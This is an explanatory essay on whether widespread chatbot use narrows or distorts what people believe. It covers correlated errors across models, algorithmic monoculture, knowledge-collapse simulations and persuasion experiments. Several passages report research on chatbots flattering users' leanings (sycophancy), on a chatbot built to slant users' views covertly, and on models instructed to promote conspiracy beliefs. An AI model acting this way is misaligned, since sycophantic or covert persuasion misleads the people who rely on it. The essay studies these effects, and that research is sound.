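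A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is therefore not inevitable. One likely reason is that there is plenty of evidence against most conspiracy theories, so a model can make many claims that are all true. In the political experiments, by contrast, the researchers assigned the model a position whether or not the evidence favoured it.

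*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and most of the changes made little difference to the effect. In later experiments, such conversations also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and in theories about events that were still developing (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*). But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models can also create such beliefs, so the benefit depends on which side someone instructs the model to take.

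### How much scale is a training choice worth?

If ten times the compute adds 1.59 points of persuasion, as the UK experiments suggest, a developer would need roughly 160 times the compute to match the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. At 5× a year, the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, that would take just over three years. The interval around the 1.59 points allows anything from about 44 to 1,900 times the compute, but even the lowest figure is much more than a tenfold increase. GPT-4o's developer may also have changed more than its post-training between the two versions.

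Size matters more for what a model can recall, as the gap between DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash on factual questions suggests. Post-training can't easily add facts that a model never stored, but it strongly affects whether the model guesses, declines to answer or fills its reply with doubtful claims.

None of these experiments gave some people a larger model and others a smaller one for everyday use and then compared their beliefs. They suggest that a larger model trained the same way is somewhat more accurate and persuasive, but they are not enough to predict that its users will end up with truer beliefs.

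## What happens when many people rely on the same few models?

When many people rely on the same few models, more of them make the same mistakes, though they don't necessarily make more mistakes overall. Different companies' models also share many errors, so switching chatbots protects people less than it seems to. Studies from 2026 find that AI is making people's writing more alike, but its effects on beliefs in everyday use look small so far.

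The argument that reach itself raises epistemic risk goes like this:

1. Many people consult a few models.
2. Those models tend to be wrong about the same things.
3. Users seldom check the answers.
4. So many people come to hold the same false beliefs, and fewer of them are in a position to notice.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and few people who read AI summaries open the cited sources. The argument therefore depends mostly on how similar the models' errors are and whether the sources people used before were any better.

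### Thirty million wrong answers a day

In mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, and about 24% of them sought information. Nobody has measured the error rate across all those messages, so the 5% here is an assumption:

**2.5 billion × 0.24 × 0.05 = 30 million wrong answers a day**

If use grows 1.45× in a year, close to ChatGPT's recent pace, and the error rate halves, the total number of errors falls to about 22 million. To keep the total constant, developers would need to cut the error rate by 31% a year. After five years, use would be 6.4 times as high, so the error rate would have to be below 0.8%.

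The assumptions that give 30 million wrong answers a day also give 570 million correct ones, which makes the error count less alarming. The count also doesn't measure how similar the errors are.

### One source or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question and believe the answer they get. Every source is right 95% of the time.

| | 1,000 independent sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
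| Average number of people misled | 50 | 50 |
| Usual result | 36 to 64 misled | nobody misled |
| Chance that everyone is misled | practically zero | 5% |

Suppose many people each rely on a source that is wrong 5% of the time. If each false belief harms only the person who holds it, the average harm is the same whether their sources are independent or they all share one. But if they decide something together by majority vote, they would almost always be right with independent sources and would be wrong 5% of the time with a shared one. A shared source does have the advantage that a developer who finds an error in it can correct it for everyone at once.

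A few independent models would remove most of the danger. If the 1,000 people were split evenly among three models, all of them would be wrong on only one question in 8,000, and a majority would be wrong on about 0.7% of questions. These figures hold only if the models make their mistakes independently.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most of which had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

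Some wrong options tempt people too, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random choice predicts. The answer key may also contain errors, in which case two good models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong. But a few pairs of models agree so often that these explanations seem insufficient. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

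More accurate models shared more of their errors. Among the 71 models, a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher agreed with others on wrong answers about 5.5 percentage points more often. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Better models may therefore make a second opinion less useful. Suppose two early models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and the second repeats the first one's wrong answer 10% of the time. Two later models are each wrong on only 5%, but the second repeats the first one's wrong answer 40% of the time. Both pairs agree on a wrong answer for 2% of questions, so a user who trusts an answer whenever the models agree is misled equally often by either pair.

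For claims that are either true or false, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

**both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))**

With error rates of 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other exposes |
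|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | 70% |
| 0.36 | 2.0% | 61% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 0% |

The middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 open-weight models. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They measured it using probes, which are simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a claim as true.

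In these data, choosing a second model from a different family hardly helped. With one type of probe, both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. For a second opinion, a model's accuracy therefore matters more than whether it comes from a different company.

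The web isn't always an independent check on a model's answer either. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article based on its list. A reader who checks ChatGPT's answer against that article will find that they agree. AI detectors wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote it.

### Similar answers and similar writing

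Models also respond alike to questions with no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 100%. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 71% and 82%. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success.

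Those scores are less striking than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score 70% to 72% even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Some convergence remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 80% two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

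*AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026) describes a test in which Emily Wenger of Duke University asked 22 models and 102 people the same questions, a comparison neither earlier study made. The models' ideas were individually more original than the people's, but they were also more similar to one another.

People who write with AI show the same pattern. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these stories more creative and enjoyable than those written without help, but the stories were also more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review of such experiments, reports an average loss of diversity of 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect but based on only six results. 刘 also describes an experiment in which AI autocomplete made Indian participants write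 more like Americans and reduced their descriptions of Diwali to generic phrases.

A river metaphor isn't a false belief, so this evidence bears only indirectly on epistemic risk. Two findings come closer:

- Chatbots may share a leaning on policy. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in place, and about 34% when the same trade-off appeared as a new proposal. Using several chatbots wouldn't remove a leaning that they all share.
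- Chatbots give people a narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search, according to University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), apparently about the same study, reports that even the most varied of 27 systems trailed web search by nearly 19%. The range had widened over three years, however, so growth in AI doesn't have to mean narrower answers.

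### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared source can do harm even if it is more accurate than the sources it replaces. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own assessor or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

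For example, say three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. A firm's own assessor ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, a firm can expect to hire someone worth:

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own assessor | Rival uses the algorithm |
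|---|---|---|
| Its own assessor | $124,200 | $122,900 |
| The algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whether or not its rival does. Yet when both use it, each gets $123,600, less than the $124,200 each would get if both used their own assessors. This is because the firm that hires second relies on the same ranking as the first, including its mistakes, while a separate assessor might spot a good candidate whom that ranking had placed last.

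The theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings put different candidates first, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first ranks candidates less accurately. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off.

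But the loss can be small. In the example, it is about 0.5% and occurs only if the algorithm picks the best candidate between roughly 59% and 61% of the time. A more accurate algorithm benefits both firms even when they share it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it covers.

Individual applicants may still suffer. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so shared error would explain only part of the gap.

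Beliefs also differ from jobs because two people can hold the same true belief without either losing anything, while two firms can't hire the same person. The theorem therefore fits cases where people gain from choosing differently, such as scientists deciding which ideas to test, better than it fits ordinary factual questions.

### Two models of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024) simulates a longer period in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. Knowledge is represented as a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to learn from the full range of knowledge at full price, learn from AI at a discount, or learn nothing. AI offers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which leaves out roughly 45% of the curve.

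People earn more when they move public knowledge closer to the truth, so neglected ideas become more valuable to find. But they estimate those rewards from past rounds and adjust slowly. Every ten rounds a new generation takes the public knowledge it inherits as the full range. The simulation measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Discount on AI | Gap after nine generations | Compared with no discount |
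|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | – |
| 20% | 0.22 | 2.4× |
| 50% | 0.40 | 4.4× |

Peterson's text gives the last ratio as 3.2, which doesn't match the gaps it reports.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI covers everything within two standard deviations, omitting only about 5% of the curve, the effect is minimal. Without new generations, public knowledge loses its tails but doesn't keep shrinking. People who learn quickly that rare ideas are valuable can also offset a large discount. It is hard to say how much of the curve real chatbots cover, because they can supply many obscure facts but do so only when asked.

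In a second model, AI does harm by being accurate. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Someone who works out a problem learns about their own case and adds a little to general knowledge. If AI gives good personal advice, people make less effort and general knowledge stops growing. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort enough in response, general knowledge eventually disappears. Halving the error rate, which helped in the earlier arithmetic, could make this loss more likely.

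Nobody knows whether people respond that strongly. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure the response, and that they assume AI itself cannot create general knowledge. That assumption looks weak now that some mathematicians credit AI with substantial contributions to their research.

People can also escape such traps by not trusting every answer. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves or copy an AI system that follows the average of what everyone knows. Copying takes little effort, but when too many people copy, too few learn anything new, and the group is no better off. The group did better when people relearned something for themselves after a copied answer failed. This requires them to notice the failure, and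 it is easier to notice that a recipe doesn't work than that a date is wrong.

### Compared with what?

People shared sources long before chatbots. A few television channels once reached most households, and Peterson notes that critics at the time feared they would make everyone think alike. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, the Financial Times writer John Burn-Murdoch writes that radio and television gave elites and experts a near-monopoly, while the printing press and TikTok amplified radical voices. *RAG Collapse* notes that writers already narrowed what they learned by relying on Google's top results. If AI replaces one shared source with another, the change in risk depends on which is more accurate and more varied.

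Chatbots may do about as well as search on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study titled *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. But search did better on variety in the study of 27 systems.

Competition also helps, though less when the competing models have the same faults. ChatGPT's share of the app market has fallen, so a fault found only in ChatGPT now affects a smaller part of that market. But nearly everyone who uses these apps is still affected if ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all have the fault.

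An accurate shared source can even correct errors that people already share, as it did in the experiments where people discussed their conspiracy beliefs with an AI. *Just the facts* reports that these conversations lost much of their effect only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning. That should give true claims an advantage wherever there is plenty of evidence for them.

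### Evidence from 2026

Each of the studies below covers part of this question. None tests it directly by comparing the factual beliefs of heavy and light AI users across a whole population.

The clearest population-wide change is in writing style. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 880,000 news articles, social media posts, political speeches and other texts. The analysis found that writing styles had become more alike since ChatGPT's release, but the overall meaning of the texts had not changed.

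Advice from AI also makes people's decisions more alike. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they leaned, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot made 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that they would move apart.

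Some of this convergence was clearly useful, because accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. But convergence was not significantly weaker on tasks without a correct answer. On those tasks, it might be needless uniformity, or people might have learned of considerations they had overlooked.

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, an analysis for the Financial Times, Burn-Murdoch found that all the main chatbots steer users away from extreme political positions. The users were simulated, as Hvylya explains, so the analysis provides evidence about what chatbots say but not about what people come to believe.

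The best field experiment tested a deliberately slanted chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited people to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into groups. For the next eight weeks, some users' chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

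The hidden slant moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single open conversation. The effect was limited mainly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had seen it mention the policy. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never saw a mention.

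A slant had more effect when people discussed the subject. Earlier in the same study, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media, and a chatbot slanted in favour of it moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. Factual errors may be more like this case, because people who get a wrong answer have usually asked the question.

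Even a tiny effect could matter at ChatGPT's scale. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden slant would change about 1 vote in 100 on a basic income proposal. Among a billion users, that would be 10 million people. But the 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 votes per 100, so the true effect could be zero.
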